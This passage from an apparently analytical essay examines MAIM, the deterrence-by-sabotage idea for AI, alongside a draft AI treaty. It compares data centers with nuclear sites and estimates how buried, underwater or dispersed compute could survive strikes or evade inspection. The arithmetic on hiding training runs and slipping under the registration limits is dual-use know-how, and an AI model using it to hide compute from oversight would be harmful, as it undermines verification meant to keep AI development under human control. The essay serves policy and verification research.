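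Hendrycks prefers the last of these, which he calls an intelligence recursion. His example is thousands of AI systems developing the next generation of AI by themselves. This is a sensible worry, since it could turn a small lead into a large one. But companies already use AI in their research and can hand over a little more of the work each month. Critics call this salami slicing, because no single step seems worth a war. Abecassis also objects that by the time AI has taken over the research, there would be very little room for error.

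MAIM's supporters reply that a red line can be vague and still work. American generals have indicated that they might use nuclear weapons in response to a devastating cyberattack, without saying how devastating, and nobody has taken down the US power grid. Delaney gives the example of Russian aircraft near NATO airspace. In both examples, though, the other side knows when it is attacking a power grid or crossing a border. A company steadily improving its research tools may not know that it is close to a foreign government's limit, and its own government may know even less. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that states might have to communicate their limits through early acts of sabotage.

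Abecassis would instead draw the line much earlier, at making advanced chips or concentrating them in data centers. Outsiders could monitor these steps more easily. But this has the same problem Yadlin described with reactors, which are easiest to attack at a stage when few other governments would accept the attack. Large AI data centers are also already running, so states would have to agree on a new rule before they could treat one as a violation. The limit in the draft treaty has the same difficulty, since DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, four times what the draft would allow.

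### How quickly does the window close?

The end of training is probably AI's closest equivalent to a reactor's start-up. By then the developer has the model weights, the file of numbers that makes up the model, and can copy them elsewhere, so bombing the data center would no longer destroy the model. The change is less sharp than with a reactor, though. Running thousands of copies still takes a great many chips, so an attack could still slow automated research.

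Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put months to years between the start of fully automated AI research and superintelligence, which they consider plenty of time. They say Abecassis thinks it could take only days or weeks. Arnold cites the philosopher Nick Bostrom's scenario of a "fast takeoff" lasting "minutes, hours, or days".

Al Kibar gives a rough idea of how long governments need to respond. Even with the decisive photographs, the United States and Israel took several months to deal with one undefended building whose purpose they agreed on. At that pace, they could respond to an AI project that took two years but might miss one that took three months.

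The draft treaty is meant to speed this up. A government accused of a violation would have 36 hours to acknowledge the complaint and five days to explain itself. If the council then ordered an inspection, the government would have to open the site within 24 hours. The process could take about a week if the council decided at once. By comparison, the IAEA's board found Iran in breach in June 2025 and did not report that finding to the Security Council until September 2026.

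Even a week could be too long, because a large data center can train a model quickly. A run of size R on N chips, each doing s useful operations a second, takes

t = R / (N · s)

Suppose each chip performs s = 10^15 FLOP per second, roughly the speed of an H100 at half its peak for low-precision arithmetic. Sixteen chips, the most anyone could own without monitoring, would take about two years to reach 10^24 FLOP, while a data center with 100,000 would take less than three hours. The same data center could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about four months.

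So a country that threw out the inspectors could break the treaty's limit the same day, though no one knows how large a training run would have to be to produce something dangerous. Existing chips are like Iran's uranium enriched to 60%, because most of the slow work is already done. Scher and colleagues acknowledge the problem and write that a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild if states destroyed their chips and chip factories. They chose to keep the chips so that people could go on using today's AI, and rely on constant monitoring instead.

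Better algorithms shorten the window further. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third of its previous level each year. To hold ability constant, a limit of 10^24 FLOP would therefore have to fall to about 4 × 10^22 after three years. After a little more than four years it would reach 10^22, the level below which the draft requires no monitoring. Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, is estimated to have cut computing needs by a factor of about seven on its own. The draft therefore restricts AI research as well as chips.

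A short window also encourages each side to attack first. Arnold describes a spiral in which a government strikes because it thinks its rival is about to sabotage it. Experts disagree about whether a faster race would make this worse. In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty is the main danger, so a faster and more open race might be safer. Miles Brundage thinks speed itself is dangerous because it makes companies and countries cut corners. Kreps's argument depends on openness, which governments have less reason to offer if rivals might use what they learn to choose targets.

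### Attacking a country with nuclear weapons

Under MAIM, nuclear powers would attack each other. Iraq, Syria and Iran had no nuclear weapons when Israel and the United States bombed them, and the United States decided against bombing China's nuclear program even before China had a bomb.

Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that American nuclear policy in 2018 left open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. A missile strike on an American data center would be even more provocative. China's leaders might decide that they would rather risk American dominance than nuclear war, and then their threats would not deter anyone.

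The political scientist James Fearon doubts that the dominance would be so complete. In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, he argues that even very advanced AI is unlikely to let a country destroy all of an enemy's nuclear weapons or block them all in flight, because the enemy can use decoys, move its weapons and keep its systems off networks. If he is right, China could still deter an American attack after falling far behind in AI, so it would have less reason to start a war over a data center. But Karl Mueller, in the same collection, warns that fear of a disarming strike could provoke an attack even if such a strike is impossible. Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, sees a great deal of hype in claims that AI will transform deterrence, and uses MAIM as an example.

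Mazarr's main objection is that MAIM reverses what made nuclear deterrence stable. During the Cold War, neither side could gain by striking first because the other could still retaliate. Under MAIM, both sides stay ready to strike first and must decide when to strike based on unclear evidence. He and his colleagues warned of a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror" in their earlier commentary.

Hendrycks and Khoja agree that MAIM works differently, but say that the race to superintelligence creates the danger. They argue that without agreed escalation steps and better communication, frightened states would attack with less restraint, and a country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose outright war. So the two sides mainly disagree about whether governments would attack if nobody had planned for it. Mazarr sees no sign so far that American or Chinese leaders think this way, which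 favors his view for now. Their thinking could change quickly if one country took a clear lead.

Yudkowsky accepts the nuclear risk because he considers extinction worse and, without a ban, very likely. His argument depends on how much an attack would reduce the chance of extinction. Suppose a strike lowers that chance by one percentage point and raises the chance of nuclear war by five. The strike is worth making only if extinction is more than five times as bad as nuclear war, and many people would agree that it is. But if the strike delays a project by a few months and the builders then carry on in secret, it may not lower the chance of extinction at all.

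A coalition led by the United States and China could attack a small country without much risk of nuclear war, so its threat would be believable. But such a country is less likely to be close to superintelligence. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the two leaders stopped, the next country would catch up in perhaps a couple of years. Enforcement against other countries would therefore be useful later, but it wouldn't restrain the leaders themselves. Under the draft treaty, the council can order a surprise inspection only by consensus, so either the United States or China could block one on its own territory. The other would then have to rely on its own spies and threats, which is something like MAIM.

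### Promising not to attack

Mazarr proposes that the United States and China formally promise not to attack each other's AI projects. Each would also hide, disperse and harden parts of its AI industry so that it wouldn't have to trust the promise completely. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also emphasizes resilience and doesn't try to slow AI down.

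This conflicts with MAIM, whose supporters want data centers to stay exposed so they can be sabotaged. It would also make the draft treaty harder to enforce, since inspectors would have more places to search. Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive gradually and unevenly, without a single moment when one country can dominate the rest. If he is right, governments would have time to adapt, and threatening to bomb each other would add danger for little benefit. But if a project could go from automated research to an uncontrollable system within months, hardened data centers would make it more difficult to stop.

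## Could strikes reach AI compute that is buried or dispersed?

Anyone can look up where the largest AI data centers are. *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, lists the Anthropic-Amazon campus at New Carlisle first, with about 1,037 megawatts for its computers, and Colossus 2 in Memphis second, with 946. The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average. Both sites stand in the open, and today they are protected mainly by the prospect of US retaliation. But a serious threat to them would give governments a reason to put AI chips under rock or spread them over many small sites.

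### Colossus 2 and Fordow

An enrichment plant uses far less power than a large AI data center. NTI's *Fordow Fuel Enrichment Plant (FFEP)* gives Fordow's design capacity as about 3,000 centrifuges. If a thousand basic centrifuges draw about 200 kilowatts, Fordow would have needed about 600 kilowatts, and Colossus 2 uses more than 1,500 times as much. Iran's newer machines probably drew more than basic ones, but even if Fordow needed five times this estimate, Colossus 2 would still use about 300 times as much power.

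| | Fordow | Colossus 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Roughly 0.6 MW | 946 MW, not counting cooling |
| Floor space | Less than one football pitch | Perhaps 25 pitches |
| Cover | 80 to 90 m of rock | None |
| Main equipment | Centrifuges that Iran makes itself | Chips that depend on a few foreign suppliers |
| Visible from orbit | Tunnel entrances, ventilation shafts | Cooling equipment, gas turbines, heat |

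The floor space for Colossus 2 is a rough estimate, scaled up from smaller data centers.

Nearly all the electricity that a chip uses turns into heat, so a data center needs cooling equipment in proportion to its power. Analysts can therefore estimate one from the other. Epoch AI's *Satellite Explorer* calculated in June 2026 that the cooling equipment at Colossus 2 could support about 850 megawatts of computing and its power supply about 900. A company filing had pointed to at least 830. Heat also shows when a site starts work. SatVu's *Thermal eyes on global data-centre expansion* advertises thermal satellite images to investors who want to know whether a new data center is running yet. An outsider cannot learn from any of this what the chips are computing.

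Nearly any state can build basic centrifuges, if Kemp is right, but very few can make advanced AI chips. According to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory they need, and only ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing circuits. After a strike, a state could build new centrifuges itself, but it would probably have to buy new AI chips, and other governments could try to stop it.

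### What Iran's drones did to Amazon

On 1 March 2026, the day after the United States and Israel began their new war on Iran, Iranian drones hit two data centers in the United Arab Emirates belonging to the cloud company Amazon Web Services (AWS). A nearby strike damaged a third AWS site, in Bahrain. Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* cites the Uptime Institute, which called this the first confirmed military attack on a cloud company of that size.

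Bisnow's *Iranian Drone Strikes Damage Amazon Data Centers* reports that the strikes damaged the buildings and disrupted their power, and that in some cases water from fire suppression caused further damage. Amazon divides its UAE region into three zones so that customers can keep working if one fails, but two went offline together. The Record's *Iranian drone strikes hit Amazon data centers in Gulf, disrupting cloud services* reports roughly 60 disrupted services. Banks, payment systems, taxi apps and food delivery had trouble.

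Amazon's services recovered slowly. By 3 March it had fully restored three services, while more than a dozen still had problems, according to Moho Amer's *Drone Strikes Hit 3 AWS Infrastructure in the UAE and Bahrain* (2026). *Iranian drone strikes disrupt AWS data centers in UAE and Bahrain* (2026) reports that services in the region were still disrupted on 11 March. On 24 March Amazon confirmed a disruption in Bahrain after drone attacks and said it was helping customers move to servers elsewhere, according to Arab News' *Amazon’s cloud arm says Bahrain service disrupted after drone attacks* (2026).

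Iran's Revolutionary Guards said they targeted the Bahrain site because the US military used it. The military runs a version of Anthropic's Claude on AWS but has not disclosed whether the attacks affected its work, according to *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE*.

So a few drones can put an ordinary data center out of action for days or weeks, using far less powerful weapons than Fordow required. But Amazon lost only a small part of its computing, and customers who could move their work got service back without waiting for repairs. If Iran hoped to deprive the US military of AI, striking three buildings in the Gulf was a poor way to do it. A company training a new model at a single site would have lost more from such a strike, at least until it found other chips.

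### Chips under rock

Digging a large enough hall is one of the easier parts of burying a data center. Koopmanschap and Barten estimate that a data center with the computing power of 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips fits into about 2,000 square meters. At that density, the equivalent of 100,000 H100s would fit inside one of the two underground halls at Natanz. That would be a serious AI project, though no longer a leading one. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* puts the top data centers of mid-2024 at about 100,000 H100-equivalents, and Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) puts the Colossus 2 site at 1.1 million.

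Power is harder to arrange. Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) estimates that 100,000 H100s need about 130 megawatts, over 200 times the estimate for Fordow. A site that draws this much from the public grid leaves traces in power lines and utility records, although Iraq hid the power supply of its enrichment plant at Tarmiya by burying the cables. A government might instead generate the power on site in secret. Scher and Thiergart point out that the reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to a few hundred megawatts.

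The heat then has to leave the mountain. To carry away heat P with air, a site needs a flow of

flow = P / (ρ · c · ΔT)

where ρ is the density of air, c is the heat it takes to warm a kilogram by one degree, and ΔT is how much the air warms up. For 130 megawatts and air that warms by 15 degrees, this comes to about 7,000 cubic meters a second, or nearly three Olympic swimming pools. Water carries far more heat. About three cubic meters a second would be enough if it warmed by 10 degrees, but the site would then need a river or the sea, with pumps and pipes. At Al Kibar, the river pumps and pipes were part of the evidence that convinced the IAEA it was looking at a reactor.

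Staff also need regular access. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 chips, the run stopped unexpectedly 419 times in 54 days, or about once every three hours. At the same rate per chip, a site with 100,000 chips would have a failure about every half hour. Outside data links matter less for an underground site, because training mostly needs very fast connections between chips in the same hall, and staff could carry the finished model out on a drive.

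The extra cost of building underground depends heavily on the rock, but it probably wouldn't stop a rich government. Colossus 2 cost about $35.8 billion. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI’s power problem?* gives a construction cost of about $12 million per megawatt, excluding chips, which would make the buildings about a third of the total. If burying them doubled their cost, the whole project would cost about a third more. Companies already run ordinary data centers in former mines and bunkers, as TeckNexus' *Underground AI Data Centers* describes, though these don't have to be secret.

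Putting chips under the sea would solve the cooling problem. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) found that power and cooling for 100,000 H100-equivalents were manageable underwater. In a two-year Microsoft test off Orkney, servers failed at about an eighth of the rate on land. But nobody could repair the failed servers, and large training runs need constant repairs. An underwater site would also need sealed steel hulls and power cables, and other countries can watch the few shipyards and cable ships that supply them. Teague and colleagues consider underwater sites less likely than underground ones or sites disguised as ordinary industry.

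As at Fordow, rock would protect an underground data center from nearly all bombs, and the best time to study it would be during construction. Scher and Thiergart warn that outsiders who see signs of digging may not be able to tell a data center from other underground construction, a problem analysts now have at Behjatabad.

Being cut off would affect a buried data center differently from a buried nuclear site. Iran filled Fordow's entrances with rock before the American raid, and uranium sealed in a tunnel stays usable. A data center without outside air or water would have to shut down within minutes, so an attacker could interrupt its work without reaching the chips. The interruption might be short, because a sudden loss of power can wreck a spinning centrifuge but usually just stops a chip. In that respect chips are more like the nearly 4,000 advanced centrifuges that Iran had installed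 but was not running in May 2025. Iran Watch thinks these were less vulnerable to shock and power loss, and that some may be salvageable.

Burial is also getting easier because chips need less power to do the same work. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate that the amount of computing chips do per watt grows about 1.6 times each year. At that rate, work that needs 130 megawatts today would need about 32 megawatts in three years.

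### One training run in many places

Developers can avoid the need for a single huge site by splitting a training run. Each site holds a copy of the model and processes its own share of the data. The sites then combine the resulting adjustments, update their copies and start the next batch. The difficulty is how long this exchange takes, which is roughly

t = L + N · b / B

where L is the delay along the cable, N the number of values in the model, b the bits used for each, and B the capacity of the link.

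Epoch AI worked through an extreme case, a training run using 10 gigawatts at 23 sites along 4,800 km of fiber. The model has 72 trillion parameters, and each batch takes about five seconds. Light covers the distance in 24 milliseconds. With links of 6 petabits a second, 30 times the capacity of one large transatlantic cable, the whole exchange of updates between sites takes about 0.22 seconds. The run would take at most 5% longer than at a single site, and the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1% of the cost of building the data centers.

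Companies have started spreading AI training across sites on a smaller scale. GeekWire's *What is an AI superfactory?* reports that Microsoft has linked data centers in Wisconsin and Atlanta, about 700 miles apart, to work as one system. OpenAI has confirmed that it trained GPT-4.5 on more than one cluster, according to Lockwood's *Multicluster training*. These sites are still enormous, and private fiber connects them. Spreading a project over a couple of dozen such sites would give an attacker more targets but would not hide any of them.

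Small sites on ordinary internet connections would be harder to find, but they work less well. At a typical home upload speed, the simple method would take about 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3, according to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025). Newer methods let each site work alone for up to 500 steps before it reports back, and compress what it sends. The copies drift apart in the meantime, which wastes computing. Going from one site to eight costs about as much as losing a third of the chips. If that pattern continues, a run on n sites needs

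1.5^(log₈ n)

times as much computing as a run on one. That is about 2.8 times for 200 sites and 6 times for 10,000. Nobody has tested it at that scale.

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) identifies Covenant-72B as the largest published training run over the internet, at 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP. That is about half of what the MIRI draft treaty would allow, and roughly a thousandth of Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4, a leading model of 2025. Macrocosmos' *Orion-100B* has since reported a distributed run with a somewhat larger model. The compute used in internet-based runs has grown about 20-fold a year, compared with about fivefold for the largest conventional runs, so the two would meet in five or six years if both trends held. Epoch AI doubts that they will, because volunteers and small companies would struggle to gather enough chips. A government that already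 owned the chips would not have this problem.

Dispersed training can also survive the loss of sites. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (Douillard, Rush and colleagues, 2026) introduced a method from Google that, as Rahman describes it, lets the sites run independently and combines their results once enough of them have reported. Its designers wanted to cope with broken hardware, but a run that can continue after a site breaks down can also continue after a site is bombed.

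### A gigawatt in 200 pieces

Suppose a government splits 1 gigawatt of AI computing into 200 sites of 5 megawatts each. Attackers find each site with probability p and disable each one they find with probability q. The power left is on average

1,000 MW × (1 − p·q)

If p is 0.8 and q is 0.9, the attackers disable 144 sites, and 56 sites with 280 megawatts remain.

Those 280 megawatts would run about 330,000 H100-equivalents at Colossus 2's ratio of chips to power. The table shows how quickly the remaining sites could complete each of two training runs, again assuming that each H100-equivalent does 10^15 operations a second. The smaller run is the limit in the MIRI draft, and the larger is the highest limit among four proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare.

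| Found (p) | Disabled if found (q) | Power left | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No attack | | 1,000 MW | 14 minutes | 10 days |
| 0.5 | 0.9 | 550 MW | 26 minutes | 18 days |
| 0.8 | 0.9 | 280 MW | 51 minutes | 35 days |
| 0.95 | 0.9 | 145 MW | 1.6 hours | 68 days |
| 0.95 | 0.99 | 60 MW | 4 hours | 5 months |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 20 MW | 12 hours | 16 months |

These times assume good links between the sites. Over ordinary internet connections, most of them would roughly double.

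An attack that destroyed 72% of the computing would therefore turn a ten-day run into a 35-day one. In a close race, those 25 days might decide who finishes first. But the attack would not enforce a limit of 10^24 FLOP, because a single surviving site could reach that in about two days. To have a 90% chance of leaving no site running, the attackers would need a 99.95% chance of finding and disabling each one.

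Attacking again wouldn't help much either. Even if the attackers disabled every site they knew about, the 40 sites they never found would still have 200 megawatts.

An 80% chance of finding a 5-megawatt site is also optimistic. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites can reliably identify data centers above about 10 megawatts, whose cooling towers look odd on such small buildings. Below that, the cooling equipment looks like a hospital's or a hotel's. In one test, a computer program recognized every data center above 10 megawatts but missed all four smaller ones. Four is a tiny sample, and intelligence agencies have better tools, but an attacker would probably need spies or utility records as well as satellites.

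The example assumes that the attackers find each site separately. But they might steal a list of all 200 addresses, in which case only about 100 megawatts would survive the first attack. They could also trace private fiber from one site to the next. Without a list or a cable to follow, they might find far fewer than 160 sites.

### What would survive a strike?

A trained model can survive the loss of every chip that trained it if its developers keep a copy elsewhere. A model with a trillion weights, at two bytes each, takes up two terabytes and fits on a portable drive. A 10-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in under half an hour. An attack halfway through a training run need not destroy the work already done if developers also store copies elsewhere during the run.

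This makes model weights resemble Iran's missing 60% enriched uranium, though weights are even easier to move. Both may need little further work, whether enrichment or training. The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues allows only a tenth as much computing for further training of an existing model as for training a new one, presumably because a little more training can matter a lot when a model is already capable.

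Model weights are harder to control than uranium because they can be copied. If inspectors return to Iran and weigh about 441 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, they will know they have found nearly all of it. They can't account for weights this way, because finding one copy doesn't show that there are no others. Uranium also leaves traces that inspectors can collect with a swab, as they did in Syria, while a copied file leaves no such residue.

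Uranium and model weights both need equipment before they become dangerous. Someone with stolen or rescued weights needs chips, which are much easier to get than working centrifuges because businesses all over the world rent them out. But a few rented servers can run only a few copies of the model, so destroying large data centers would still limit what its owner could do.

Weights also go out of date, unlike uranium, which will be just as useful in 2045 as it was in 2025. Training methods are improving so quickly that a hidden model would soon fall behind new ones, unless the attack had stopped everyone from making them. But a model that was dangerous on the day of the attack would still be dangerous.

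The methods and the people who know them would survive too. Iran kept its centrifuge expertise after the bombing, and much AI research is already public. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) lists 28 ways to verify compliance with limits on AI research like those in the draft treaty, including some for finding secret projects, but checking what people are thinking about is bound to be harder than checking a building.

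Finally, the sites on Epoch AI's public list of large data centers hold only about 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. An attacker who destroyed every site on the list would leave about 17 million chips untouched, though intelligence agencies surely know where many of those chips are.

### Tracking chips and inspecting sites

Governments could instead control the chips before anyone hides them. Few companies can make advanced chips, so Koopmanschap and Barten think officials could track every new one from the factory to a monitored data center, or halt production if tracking failed. They consider secret factories for such chips infeasible today. Factory controls don't cover the chips that already exist, and there are enough of those for a large secret project.

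Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the 20.2 million chips to the company that owns them. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but about a million of the other 4.5 million, and they treat that remainder as a rough upper limit on the largest hidden cluster. One site with a million chips would be nearly impossible to miss, and they consider even 100,000 difficult to conceal. But they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents if a government tries hard to conceal them. By the earlier arithmetic, 100,000 H100-equivalents could complete a run of 10^27 FLOP in about four months.

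Inspectors have one great advantage over bombers, which is that finding a single illegal site can be enough. If they visit a random share f of the places where a cluster could be, and there are k clusters, the chance that they find at least one is

1 − (1 − f)^k

*Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* (Parshall, 2026) estimates that about 235,000 places in the United States could each hide a small cluster behind their normal electricity use, and that a run of 10^26 FLOP would need about 130 such clusters. Inspectors who visited 5,300 of these places (2.3%) over two years would have a 95% chance of finding at least one cluster. To find 90% of the clusters in the same way, an attacker would have to visit more than 210,000 places. Finding one cluster would not stop the others, but it would expose the cheating while other governments still had time to respond.

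Utilities have already done something similar. In the early 2010s, cannabis growers in British Columbia were stealing about 850 gigawatt-hours of electricity a year. Parshall estimates that they had about 4,000 sites at the peak, each using about as much power as a 16-chip cluster. The power company compared the electricity entering each part of its network with what customers' meters recorded, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

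However, the growers did not control the power company. Parshall's estimates apply to a private group hiding from its own government in a country where inspectors can trust the meters. They also assume that inspectors who visit a site always find the cluster if there is one. A government hiding its own project could falsify the records and choose which buildings inspectors enter, as Iraq did before 1991. Baker and colleagues' *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) suggests checking satellite images and the records of companies that supply data centers, but acknowledges that a well-hidden site with good security would be hard to detect with these methods.

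Dispersed training exposes a gap in the draft treaty. Rahman found that developers could exceed every existing or proposed limit using clusters too small to require registration under the treaty's 16-chip rule. Rahman concludes that technical measures alone are not enough, but that chip registries, whistleblowers, surprise inspections and ordinary intelligence work could together restore oversight. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) adds a limit on memory, which MIRI says would nearly double the cost of cheating and require five times as many sites. The extra sites would need more technicians, any of whom might reveal the operation.

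Dispersed compute may become harder to strike. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that if distributed training keeps improving, the largest training runs could become harder to detect within a decade. That would weaken inspections, and strikes even more, because attackers need to find nearly all of the compute.

Strikes, unlike inspections, can be used against a government that refuses to let anyone in. But threatening strikes makes refusal more likely. A registry of every AI chip and its address would be very useful to inspectors, but it would also be a list of targets, so a government that expected to be bombed would have good reason to leave some chips off it. War on the Rocks argues more generally, in an article on AI arms control, that each extra measure of assurance may reveal something of strategic value. Iran already makes this argument about its uranium.

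Even an imperfect registry of AI chips would help if cooperation later broke down. The IAEA knows roughly how much Iranian uranium it is looking for because its inspectors measured the stock until shortly before the first strikes. Nobody has a comparable count of AI chips, and governments that started bombing data centers without one would not know how many chips they still had to find.
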